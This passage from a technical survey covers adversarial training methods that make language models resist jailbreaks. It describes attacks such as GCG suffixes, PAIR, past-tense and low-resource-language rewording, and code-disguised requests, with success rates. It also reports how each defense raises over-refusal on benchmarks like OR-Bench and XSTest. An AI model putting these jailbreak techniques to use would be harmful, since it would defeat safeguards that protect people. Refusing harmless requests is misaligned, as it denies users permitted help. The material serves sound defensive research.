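The model answered 97.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, slightly more than before training. This is weak evidence about over-refusal in general, because the training data included 150 other prompts from XSTest.

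One limitation of ReFAT is that it perturbs only harmful requests, so the model could learn to recognize the perturbation. In the example, every perturbed request has a first coordinate of exactly 0, while harmless requests average 1, so the model could learn to refuse whenever that coordinate is 0 without learning anything else about harmful requests. CAT and targeted LAT also leave benign requests unperturbed, so a model might learn to recognize their perturbations too. The improvement against PAIR suggests that ReFAT taught the model more than this shortcut, but the experiments don't rule out that the model partly relies on it.

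Training against a single direction may also be too narrow. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusal involves more than one direction. If so, ReFAT doesn't cover other ways of suppressing refusal. GCG still succeeded against the ReFAT model with prompts that made it answer in another language or in colloquial speech. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the harmless instructions used to compute the direction, which contained little of either.

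The direction can also change as the model becomes more robust. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) found that after LAT, Llama 2's activations for harmful and harmless requests were harder to separate, and suggested that a single direction captured refusal less well than before. ReFAT regularly updates the direction as the model changes, but always represents refusal as a single vector.

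### Choosing many directions together

In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a single perturbation per step exposes the model to only one kind of harmful behavior. Targeted LAT keeps eliciting the same sort of reply, and removing the refusal direction mostly produces direct compliance. Real jailbreaks also elicit role-play, code and replies in other languages. The paper's adversary therefore searches for many directions at once, without using a harmful reply as a target.

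The adversary starts with $K$ random vectors $v_1,\dots,v_K$ of length 1. It adds $\lambda v_k$ to the activation of every token at an early layer $s$ and measures how far this moves the activations at a later layer $t$, averaged over $N$ harmful prompts:

$$c_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[h_t\big(x_i;\,h_s+\lambda v_k\big)-h_t\big(x_i;\,h_s\big)\Big]$$

It then adjusts all the vectors together to maximize the nuclear norm of the matrix $C=[c_1,\dots,c_K]$, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values:

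$$\max_{\|v_1\|=\dots=\|v_K\|=1}\ \|C\|_*$$

This objective rewards three properties. Each direction must shift the later activations a long way. It must also shift them similarly across prompts, because shifts of (3, 0) on one prompt and (−3, 0) on another average to zero. Finally, the directions must have different effects. If two directions both cause an average shift of (3, 0), the nuclear norm is $\sqrt{18}$, or about 4.2. If one causes (3, 0) and the other (0, 3), the norm is 6, the maximum for two shifts of length 3.

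The objective has no term for harm. The search still finds harmful replies because models normally refuse the harmful prompts it uses, so a large change in behavior often means compliance. In one run with 64 directions, the share of harmful replies rose from 17% to 67% after nine steps. A measure of how many different meanings the harmful replies expressed rose from 0.07 to 0.70.

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why the search should spread its effort over many directions. They measure the spread by the effective rank,

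$$r_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\sigma_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $C$. A gradient step that increases the nuclear norm adds the same amount to every positive singular value, which makes them more equal. With singular values of 4 and 1, for instance, the effective rank is 25/17, or 1.47. Adding 1 to each gives 49/29, or 1.69.

The proof covers a step taken directly on $C$, but the search can change $C$ only through the vectors at the earlier layer. In the same run, the effective rank fell from 55 to 22 after one step and then rose to about 42. The final shifts were therefore less varied than those the random directions had produced, but many more of them led to harmful replies.

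After ten search steps, the developer trains the model for 20 steps to refuse the harmful prompts under each of the directions. The adversary also adds the directions to benign prompts, where the model must keep its predictions close to those of the original model, so it can't simply refuse whenever it detects a perturbation. Adding the same vector to harmful and benign activations also leaves the distance between them unchanged at that layer, so no single direction can make the two groups overlap there if they were separate before. Both properties should limit over-refusal, although Chen and colleagues did not test them separately.

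They used 64 directions, with layer 10 as the early layer and layer 20 as the later one. The strength $\lambda$ was 15 for Qwen2.5-7B but 1.5 for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which illustrates that the size of a perturbation means little unless the model is specified. On Qwen, increasing $\lambda$ beyond 15 made the model slightly less robust and clearly increased over-refusal.

### Results on three models

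The table gives StrongREJECT scores, multiplied by 100, for seven attacks together and for two of them separately. The CodeChameleon attack hides requests in code. The last column gives the share of OR-Bench's harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model refused.

| Model | Training | Seven-attack average | CodeChameleon | Few-shot | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 29.4 | 23.3 | 18.3 | 5.6% |
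| | Targeted LAT | 10.2 | 19.9 | 5.8 | 21.5% |
| | ReFAT | 8.9 | 18.9 | 4.8 | 16.7% |
| | Target-free | 4.1 | 6.3 | 1.7 | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 15.7 | 22.3 | 12.2 | 10.0% |
| | Targeted LAT | 6.6 | 19.2 | 6.8 | 38.4% |
| | ReFAT | 7.2 | 18.7 | 8.2 | 29.9% |
| | Target-free | 4.2 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 19.5% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 50.8 | 25.9 | 40.6 | 1.2% |
| | Targeted LAT | 12.7 | 22.8 | 9.1 | 4.7% |
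| | ReFAT | 12.1 | 22.3 | 8.1 | 3.6% |
| | Target-free | 5.3 | 8.9 | 3.2 | 4.2% |

Target-free training had the lowest average on every model. Its advantage was clearest against CodeChameleon, which the other methods barely affected. Some of the directions it found made models reply in code. On Llama, CodeChameleon accounts for nearly two-thirds of the improvement over targeted LAT, though targeted LAT was better against few-shot attacks.

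Over-refusal rose on all three models. Target-free training increased it less than the other methods on Qwen and Llama, but ReFAT increased it slightly less on Mistral. The refusal rates may understate over-refusal because Chen and colleagues included 1,000 other OR-Bench prompts in their training data. General helpfulness changed little. A judge preferred the target-free models' answers to the original models' 47.6% to 48.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

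Chen and colleagues tested whether the variety of directions matters by training Qwen in four ways: without perturbations, with one targeted direction, with 512 directions, and with the 64 most dissimilar of those 512. The model trained on 64 directions was as robust as the one trained on 512, and both were much more robust than the other two. They take this as causal evidence that the range of behaviors matters more than the number of directions.

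The experiment shows that most of the 512 directions were redundant, but not that the 64 had to be dissimilar. Showing that would require a comparison with 64 directions chosen at random or for their similarity. In a separate test of $K$, robustness also improved little beyond 64, so any 64 directions from this search might have been enough. The model trained on one direction isn't a clean comparison either, because its adversary aimed at a fixed reply.

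Finding directions together also saves time. Finding all 64 took about 0.77 seconds, an average of 0.012 seconds each, while targeted LAT took 0.85 seconds to find one. The ten steps take 20 passes, or about 0.3 per direction, but each pass handles 64 perturbed copies of the activations and needs about 64 times as much memory for them.

### Perturbations that match no prompt

Like embedding perturbations, latent perturbations can produce states that no prompt could. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an adversary limited to states that known prompts produce would find only failures the developer could already have found. The drawback is that it makes the training more conservative.

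The results above are consistent with that concern. Llama 3's MMLU score fell, and Chen and colleagues found that targeted LAT raised its refusal rate on OR-Bench from 10.0% to 38.4%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their version of the model still complied with 99.8% of benign requests, but they used different requests and training data. None of these experiments shows that impossible states caused the losses. To test that, a developer would have to compare ordinary perturbations with equally strong ones restricted to states that real prompts can produce.

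The shape of the limit may contribute. An $L_2$ limit allows the same distance in every direction, but activations naturally vary much more in some directions than in others, so a perturbation that is unremarkable in one direction can be far outside the normal range in another. Sheshadri and colleagues rescaled the limit to match this variation when training Llama 2 to forget the Harry Potter books. The model kept more of its general ability but forgot less of the books. They had also changed which parameters they trained, so the rescaling may not explain these results. Casper and colleagues found no clear difference when they rescaled distances in their experiments.

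Latent perturbations can also miss states that real prompts produce. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding a vector to existing activations reaches only nearby states along straight lines, even with many directions, while real jailbreaks probably involve more complicated changes. A long invented backstory, for example, adds tokens and changes which parts of the prompt the model attends to. Their results give some indication of this limit, since TAP, which rewrites the whole request, was the most successful remaining attack on Qwen and Mistral, with scores of 11.6 and 11.2. Chen and colleagues suggest adversaries that adapt the perturbation to each prompt or combine changes nonlinearly.

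### What cheaper versions keep

LAT doesn't search over text, but finding perturbations still takes up much of its computation. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that eight search steps take about two-thirds of the total. Its method reduces this by searching on a smaller copy of the model, with a quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward layers removed, and applying the resulting perturbations to the full model. It also freezes the model's own parameters and trains only a small correction to one layer's activations, restricted to a few directions.

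The experiments used classifiers, not models that write replies. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B classifying movie reviews, with computation measured in trillions of operations per training step.

| Training | GCG success rate | Clean accuracy | Parameters trained | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 98% | – | – |
| R2D2 | 58% | 100% | 100% | 3,750 |
| CAT | 8% | 98% | 0.56% | 185 |
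| LAT | 2% | 95% | 100% | 167 |
| Low-rank LAT | 15% | 98% | 0.0066% | 140 |

The more efficient version kept most of the protection against GCG while training less than a ten-thousandth of the parameters. Averaged over three models, it cut computation by 29.6% compared with full LAT, and peak memory by 57% to 74%. It lost more robustness in other tests. On Qwen-2.5-3B, suffixes of random tokens succeeded 38% of the time and GCG's optimized suffixes 26%. After full LAT, the random suffixes succeeded only 6% of the time. He and colleagues suggest that random suffixes cover a wider range of changes than the perturbations used in training.

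Full LAT was also more robust to GCG than CAT on all three models. This is a useful comparison of inner layers with embeddings, because an attack on a classifier directly targets the wrong label, so the choice of a harmful reply can't affect the result. However, LAT trained all the parameters and CAT less than 1%, which could explain some of the difference.

The correction's location matters as much as its size. On the smallest model, Pythia-1.4B, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token and 26% when it covered the last 20. He and colleagues prove that changes to earlier tokens can reach the output through the attention mechanism if those tokens aren't corrected. Corrections in late layers also worked much worse than those in early or middle layers, probably because the perturbation had already spread through most of the model.

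The smaller copy has to approximate the full model well. Removing the quarter of neurons with the least influence on the loss raised GCG's success rate only from 26% to 33%. Removing half raised it to 89%, and removing a random quarter raised it to 95%. Clean accuracy stayed high after removing either quarter, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would not have noticed that removing a random quarter had made the adversary too weak to train against.

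## Which harmful requests the adversary starts from

The adversaries described so far start from a fixed list of harmful requests and look for changes to those requests that make the model comply. Even a perfect search around them can miss a prompt that resembles none of them. Hu and colleagues argue that this is why models trained against elaborate attacks still fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense.

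### Search error and coverage error

Let $q$ be the distribution of prompts $x$ and harmful replies $\hat y$ that the developer cares about, and let $\Delta$ be the set of permitted perturbations. The developer would like to minimize the population robust risk

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,\hat y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\hat y)\Big]$$

but has only a finite training set, and so minimizes the average of the same quantity over that set. This can go wrong in two ways. Search error arises when the inner search misses the worst perturbation of a training prompt. Coverage error arises when the training set leaves out kinds of prompts that people write.

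In the earlier example with prompts A and B, the true worst case was an average loss of 0.75, but a search that stopped at the near variants found only 0.4. Suppose people also write a third prompt, C, as often as each of the other two, and its worst variant has a loss of 2.4. The population risk is then (1.1 + 0.4 + 2.4)/3, or 1.3. Searching for longer can remove the 0.35 of the gap between 0.4 and 1.3 that comes from search error, but not the 0.55 that comes from coverage error.

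### The past tense and translation

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used a language model to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, with up to 20 attempts for each. R2D2 answered 23% of the original requests and 98% of them when reworded. Under a stricter judge, the figures were 21% and 56%. Some of the increase comes from having 20 attempts, but on GPT-4o a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 1% for direct requests. Rewording in the future tense worked on R2D2 nearly as often, so the weakness was not specific to the past tense.

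The failure was easy to fix once the researchers knew about it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense versions of 50 requests, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero, but the model also refused 22% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 3%. With 2% refusals, the attack succeeded 24% of the time and the model refused 6% of the harmless requests. The fix didn't require a search for adversarial prompts, which suggests that the original problem was mostly a lack of past-tense requests in the training data.

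Translation is a less clear case. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three chat models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages common on the web and 43.9% in the least common ones. Failure to recognize harm in a language the models know poorly only partly explains this gap. A direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts in common languages also separated them well in most of the rare ones, but harmful prompts in rare languages scored lower along it, often too low to trigger a refusal.

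If the problem is partly a misplaced threshold, a few examples in a new language may correct much of it. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language to build a classifier that strengthens or removes this direction as the model replies. With the classifier, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts averaged 54.5 percentage points in the rare languages, compared with about 34 for the unmodified models. A latent adversary that lowers activations along such a direction might prepare a model for languages missing from its training data, though this study did not include adversarially trained models.

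*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages no longer worked well on its own against the models it tested, partly because machine translation into those languages is poor. A harmless answer to a translated request may also mean that the model didn't understand it. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could identify the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in four lower-resource languages. A low attack success rate in such a language can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

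### Generating prompts from harmful replies

A developer could add past-tense and translated requests to the training set, but would still have to think of every other kind of rewording. Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), the method that Hu and colleagues propose, generates the prompts instead. An ordinary chat model writes from left to right, so it can't easily work out which prompts would lead to a given reply. A diffusion language model fills in missing text anywhere in a document, so the developer can fix the reply and have the model fill in the prompt. DAT has four steps:

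1. Take a harmful reply from a dataset and set aside the request that came with it. Hu and colleagues used *HarmBench*'s training requests.
2. Have a diffusion model, LLaDA-8B, write 1,000 prompts that could have preceded the reply.
3. Try each prompt on the model to be trained, score the replies with StrongREJECT's judge, and keep the 16 prompts that score highest. This gave 1,600 prompts in all.
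4. Perturb the embeddings of these prompts with CAT's search and train on the toward and away losses, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinary conversations.

The generated prompts reduce coverage error, and the perturbations reduce search error. Hu and colleagues chose a diffusion model because its prompts varied more than those of GCG and another automated attack, and the ones that worked on Llama 3 8B transferred more often to five other models. They call such prompts data-specific because the prompts seem to exploit something models learn from shared training data rather than one model's quirks.

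The perturbations have an effectively infinite radius, so only the number of search steps limits them: 20 for Llama 3 8B and 40 for Qwen2.5-14B. With an infinite radius, a perfect search could move the embeddings anywhere, so every seed prompt with the same number of tokens would have the same worst case. The wording of the seed prompt matters only because the search stops early and stays fairly close to where it began.

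### What the fidelity bound covers

Hu and colleagues justify the generated prompts with a theorem. Let $\tilde q$ be the distribution of natural text restricted to pairs whose reply is harmful, and let $p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid\hat y)$ be the diffusion model's distribution over prompts for a given reply. Suppose the robust loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\tilde q}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\tilde q(\cdot\mid\hat y),\,p_{\text{diff}}(\cdot\mid\hat y)\big)\Big]\le\varepsilon$$

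where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of prompts. Then

$$\big|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\big|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

where $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$ is the robust risk on the diffusion model's prompts. The proof fixes a harmful reply and uses the fact that the average of a function between $-M$ and $M$ can differ by at most $2M\cdot\mathrm{TV}$ between two distributions. Averaging over replies gives the result. If $M=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, for example, the two risks differ by at most 1.

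The theorem averages over prompts that precede harmful replies in natural text, weighted by how often they occur. This population contains no benign requests, so the theorem has no bearing on over-refusal. It also differs from the prompts attackers send, because attackers look for prompts that work. Both risks draw replies from the same distribution, so the theorem doesn't cover the error from using a small dataset of harmful replies. For example, if the dataset has no replies about fraud, the diffusion model won't be asked for prompts about it.

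The usual losses also violate the assumption of a bounded loss, since the toward loss has no upper limit and the away loss has no lower limit. Hu and colleagues point out that a developer can clip the loss to satisfy the assumption, but they removed CAT's cut-offs in their own experiments. A particular model's loss may still have a maximum, but $M$ could then be so large that the bound is useless.

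They don't estimate $\varepsilon$ either. Small differences in how two models choose each token add up over a long prompt, so $\varepsilon$ could be close to 1, where the bound is $2M$, which holds for any two distributions. Finally, the theorem concerns the diffusion model's whole distribution, whereas DAT keeps 16 of every 1,000 prompts. The filter favors the prompts that do the most damage, which is probably good for robustness but makes the training set a less faithful sample of that distribution. The theorem is better read as a reason to want a good generator than as a guarantee for the trained model.

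### What DAT achieved

The table shows attack success rates on 100 requests for Llama 3 8B, along with the share of XSTest's safe prompts that each model answered. "Random edits" shuffles letters within words and randomly changes capitalization and individual characters. "Repeated requests" sends the original request 1,000 times. The MixAT version shown was also trained on GCG suffixes.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random edits | Repeated requests | Diffusion prompts | Any of the five | XSTest answered |
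|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Targeted LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts, unperturbed | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

At least one attack succeeded on 36% of requests after DAT, compared with 77% to 94% after the three earlier methods. All four methods reduced XSTest compliance by about the same amount, so DAT's advantage doesn't come from refusing more harmless requests. The results for Qwen2.5-14B were similar, with at least one attack succeeding on 18% of requests after DAT, 75% after MixAT and 93% after CAT.

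Nearly all of this advantage comes from the diffusion attack, which generates prompts by the same method that DAT trains on, although the test requests are different. The figures imply that at least one of the other four attacks succeeded on 13% to 17% of requests after CAT, 4% to 10% after MixAT and 8% to 18% after DAT. Without the diffusion attack, DAT would look no better than CAT and perhaps worse than MixAT. Hu and colleagues also used LAT and MixAT models that other researchers had released, so those models differ from DAT in more than the training adversary.

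The diffusion attack reveals a serious weakness in the earlier methods, and DAT greatly reduces it. But Hu and colleagues did not test the past-tense and translated requests that motivate the paper, so it is unclear how much DAT helps with them.

The ablations separate the two errors fairly well. Training on unperturbed generated prompts protected against other generated prompts but hardly at all against random edits, while CAT did the reverse. Each method left 88% of requests open to at least one attack. Combining them reduced this to 36%, although the diffusion attack succeeded slightly more often than after training on generated prompts alone.

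Another experiment varied the number of prompts generated per harmful behavior. Increasing it from 1 to 16 cut the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%, while XSTest compliance stayed around 40%. This is consistent with more prompts covering the distribution better.

Which prompts the developer keeps matters even more. Hu and colleagues trained models on either the 16 prompts per behavior most likely to elicit the harmful reply or the 16 least likely, and adjusted the models to have equal compliance. The model trained on the most effective prompts resisted the diffusion attack on 78% of requests, compared with 39% for the model trained on the least effective. Training on a single effective prompt gave 46%, still better than 16 ineffective ones.

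They conclude that training prompts must come from the region of natural language where harmful replies are likely. But the ineffective prompts came from the same diffusion model, and the filter tested whether a prompt worked on the target model, not whether it sounded natural. The result shows that training needs prompts that currently succeed. Showing that naturalness also matters would require comparing natural and unnatural prompts that are equally successful.

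### Combining text and embedding attacks

DAT is one way of moving the center of the embedding ball. *MIXAT* had already done this with paraphrases, and it tested how best to combine the two kinds of attack. Let $R(x)$ be the set of paraphrases of a request $x$, and let $B(x,\epsilon)$ be the ball of embedding perturbations around it. The simplest combination is the union

$$R(x)\cup B(x,\epsilon)$$

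which contains the unperturbed paraphrases and the perturbed versions of the original request. A variant called DualAT trains on this set, choosing one kind of attack for each batch. MixAT also perturbs the paraphrases, so its set is a union of balls:

$$B(x,\epsilon)\ \cup\bigcup_{x'\in R(x)}B(x',\epsilon)$$

By default, half of the batches use the original requests and half use paraphrases, which draw at random on 40 persuasion strategies.

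On Zephyr 7B, at least one of seven attacks succeeded on 22.5% of requests after DualAT and 15.0% after MixAT. On Llama 3 8B, the rates were 37.5% and 25.0%. With only 40 test requests, these are differences of three and five requests. Models trained with MixAT also answered more of XSTest's safe prompts. Zephyr answered 74.0% after MixAT and 47.2% after DualAT, and Llama answered 40.0% and 32.8%. MixAT's set contains DualAT's, so here the larger set caused less over-refusal.

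Keeping the attacks up to date also helped. When the researchers generated them all in advance against the original model, the any-attack rate roughly doubled on both models. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training examples cut the rate to 7.5% on Zephyr and 15.0% on Llama, but training took about eight times as long.

### What image models show about unions

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) studied unions earlier, in image classifiers. In its method, the developer searches separately for each type of perturbation and trains on either the worst result or all of them. The paper proves that for some data, robustness to one type makes a classifier vulnerable to another. Suppose an image has one strong clue to its label and many weak ones. An attacker who can slightly change every pixel can reverse all the weak clues, and one who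 can greatly change a single pixel can reverse the strong one, so one of them can fool the classifier whichever clues it relies on.

The conflict was milder on real images. On CIFAR-10, the best specialized classifiers were 71.0% accurate when the attacker could make a small change to each pixel and 66.2% accurate when the limit applied to the total change. A classifier trained against both attacks was 61.1% accurate when the attacker could use whichever worked better on each image. It could have reached 66.2% if there had been no conflict.

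Training against each attack separately can also leave a model vulnerable to combinations of them. One classifier trained on small pixel changes and on small rotations and shifts was 65.7% accurate against an attacker who used one or the other. Accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker combined weaker versions of both. This may help explain why MixAT did better than DualAT, since only MixAT trains on paraphrases whose embeddings have also been perturbed.

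Separate searches can also miss the worst point in a union. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, used a single search that, at each iteration, tries a step of every perturbation type and keeps the one with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy against three types of perturbation from 40.6% with the best simpler method to 47.0%. Their search uses gradients for every type, so it wouldn't apply directly to paraphrases.

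All of this improves robustness to attacks the developer has already listed. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) notes that earlier defenses against several attacks assumed the developer knew all of them in advance, and proposes updating image classifiers as new attacks appear. If persuasive paraphrases, GCG suffixes and small embedding changes all leave out requests reworded in the past tense, the union of the three also leaves them out, however thoroughly the developer searches it.

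The 77% success rate of diffusion prompts against MixAT fits this account. Hu and colleagues blame MixAT's reliance on attacks tailored to one model, such as GCG. That can't be the whole explanation, because MixAT's paraphrases come from general persuasion strategies and its training doesn't optimize them against the model. It seems more likely that persuasion is too narrow a category of rewording. A template-free attacker like the one Markasserithodi and colleagues trained might find others. Chen and colleagues instead widen the range of harmful behaviors that the adversary elicits, which doesn't require a larger collection of prompts.

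### Grouping different versions of one request

Adding more disguised harmful requests can teach a model to refuse the disguise, as CHASE's results on fiction suggested. In *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by putting harmful and benign requests into the same seven kinds of framing, such as an academic or fictional setting. They group all the versions of each request together. Their 250 harmful and 500 benign requests become 5,750 training examples, including some undisguised harmful ones. For each disguised request, the model learns to restate the original request and then reply as it would have to the original.

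The framings stay fixed during training, so there is no adversary searching for the worst one. The method changes only the seed requests. One version, WIFA-Boost, trains on this data and then trains again with the benign requests undisguised. Another, A-GCRT, adds a loss that compares versions of the same request. It computes a score $s$ for each version, which is positive if the model is leaning toward a refusal as its reply begins and negative if it is leaning toward an answer. For three versions of a harmful request with mean score $\bar s$, the extra loss is

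$$0.3\left[\frac13\sum_{i=1}^{3}(s_i-\bar s)^2+\max(0,\,5-\bar s)\right]$$

The first term makes the model treat all versions alike, and the second pushes it toward refusing. Scores of 6, 4 and −1, for example, have a mean of 3 and a variance of 8.67, so the extra loss is 0.3 × (8.67 + 2), or 3.2. For benign requests, the second term becomes $\max(0,\,5+\bar s)$, which pushes the model toward answering.

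Wu and colleagues tested both versions on 15 attack families not used in training. The table averages the results for Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

| | No extra training | WIFA-Boost | A-GCRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of 15 unseen attack families | 47.2% | 9.7% | 12.4% |
| Success of past-tense rewording alone | 25.8% | 7.8% | 13.7% |
| Success of GCG | 47.1% | 8.9% | 21.8% |
| OR-Bench's hard prompts refused | 24.2% | 52.4% | 28.3% |

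Neither version trained on past-tense requests, but both made the models more robust to them, though the improvement was smaller than for the 15 families as a whole. On Mistral, past-tense requests still succeeded 17.0% of the time after WIFA-Boost and 25.5% after A-GCRT, down from 32.0%. Some of the unseen families also resemble the training framings. At least five ask the model to take on an unrestricted persona, much as two of the seven training framings do. WIFA-Boost made both Qwen and Llama more vulnerable to a cipher-based attack than the original models were.

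WIFA-Boost more than doubled the refusal rate on harmless but suspicious-looking prompts. A-GCRT increased it only slightly on average and reduced it on Qwen, from 25.7% to 17.4%. But that improvement depended on the target score, which was set to 5. The refusal rate was 29.3% with a target score of 2.5 and 49.4% with 7.5.

The ablations on Qwen only partly support the idea that shared framings stop a model from refusing requests because of their disguise. Before any second stage or extra loss, training that restated requests and left the benign ones undisguised gave a refusal rate of 52.9% on OR-Bench. Disguising the benign requests too raised the rate to 69.7%, although that run also used seven times as many benign examples. Only A-GCRT's full extra loss brought the rate below the original model's 25.7%. The rate was 74.5% with only the first term of that loss and 48.7% with only the second.

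Disguising the benign requests raised the average refusal rate from 47.5% to 63.6% on five altered versions of another set of harmful requests. Part of this gain came from requests written in a simple cipher, and judges disagree about how often models refuse these. One judge found that the original Qwen model refused 10.2% of them, and another found that it refused 97.7%.

Wu and colleagues suggest adding new jailbreaks to the groups as they are discovered. A developer would apply each new jailbreak to existing harmful and benign requests and so wouldn't need to label every new prompt by hand, though someone would still have to discover the jailbreak first.

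## Giving more weight to the hardest examples

After choosing which prompts to train on, a developer also has to decide how much weight to give each one. Ordinary training averages the loss over all prompts, so an attack that still works gets no more weight than one the model already resists. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) with an f-divergence keeps the same attacks but gives more weight to those with a high loss.

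### The log-sum-exp form

Suppose the search has finished and the model's losses on the $n$ attacked prompts are $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$. A reweighting adversary chooses weights $q_i$ that add up to 1. For the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the distance from equal weights is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q)=\sum_i q_i\log(nq_i)$$

and the adversary maximizes $\sum_i q_i\ell_i$ while keeping this distance within a radius $\varepsilon$. It is easier to begin with a price $\tau$ per unit of distance instead of a limit:

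$$\max_q\ \Big\{\sum_i q_i\ell_i-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q)\Big\}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero, and requiring the weights to add up to 1, gives

$$q_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}$$

If we put these weights back into the objective, the terms containing $\ell_i$ cancel and leave the log-sum-exp

$$\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}\Big)$$

To return to a limit, note that for any weights within the radius, $\sum_i q_i\ell_i$ is at most the log-sum-exp plus $\tau\varepsilon$. This holds for every $\tau$, and the bound is exact when the weights above use up the whole radius. Therefore

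$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(q)\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_i q_i\ell_i\;=\;\inf_{\tau>0}\Big\{\tau\varepsilon+\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}\Big)\Big\}$$

The developer no longer has to search over $n$ weights, only over the single number $\tau$, called the temperature.

For example, suppose four attacked prompts have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.1. Their plain average is 0.6.

| Temperature | Weight on the hard example | Weight on each easy example | Log-sum-exp | Distance from equal weights |
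|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 1.05 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | 1.82 | 1.38 |

*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) studies this objective with $t=1/\tau$. The objective approaches the average loss as the temperature $\tau$ rises and the maximum loss as $\tau$ falls to zero. At high temperatures, it is roughly the average plus a multiple of the variance of the losses. The paper also shows that the curvature of the objective can grow in proportion to $t$, so very uneven weights make it harder to optimize.

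Multiplying every loss by the same number changes the weights if the temperature is fixed, but not if the radius is fixed. In the example, a radius of 0.1 corresponds to a temperature of about 2.2 and gives the hard example a weight of 0.46. If every loss were ten times as large, the same radius would still give it a weight of 0.46, but a temperature of 2.2 would give it nearly all the weight.

The method gives high-loss examples more weight, whatever the cause of the loss. The fourth prompt might be a dangerous attack that the model hasn't learned to resist, or a harmless request that someone mislabeled as harmful. At a temperature of 1, it gets 71% of the weight in either case.

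### Why reweighting may return the ordinary classifier

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that f-divergence DRO can lead to the same classifier as ordinary training. Their first theorem uses the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for every mistake and 0 otherwise, so the adversary can do no better than to raise the weight of all mistakes equally. The reweighted error rate therefore depends only on the ordinary error rate. With a KL radius of 0.1, an error rate of 10% becomes about 26%, and 20% becomes about 40%. As long as the reweighted rate stays below 100%, the classifier with the lowest ordinary error rate also has the lowest reweighted one.

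Suppose one classifier misses every harmful request in a language that makes up 5% of the data, while another misses a random 6% of all requests. Like ordinary training, reweighting selects the first, even though it fails completely in that language.

In practice, developers train with a smooth substitute for the 0-1 loss. The second theorem covers common substitutes that are classification-calibrated, meaning that minimizing them also minimizes the error rate if the model can represent any function. It assumes such a model, exact knowledge of the training distribution, and a divergence defined by a differentiable function $f$. Under these assumptions, DRO gives the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution, at least wherever the worst-case distribution puts any weight.

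The third theorem allows for limited data and a limited model, but requires a differentiable loss and a model whose output is a single number. Any parameters at which DRO's gradient is zero also give a zero gradient in ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily. For KL at a fixed temperature, this is because the logarithm is increasing, so minimizing the log-sum-exp is the same as minimizing the plain average of $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$. At a temperature of 1, losses of 0.1 and 2.1 become 1.1 and 8.2. For the usual convex classification losses, the steeper loss is still calibrated under a mild condition that always holds for KL. Minimizing it therefore still leads toward the best classifier for the training distribution, but is more sensitive to outliers.

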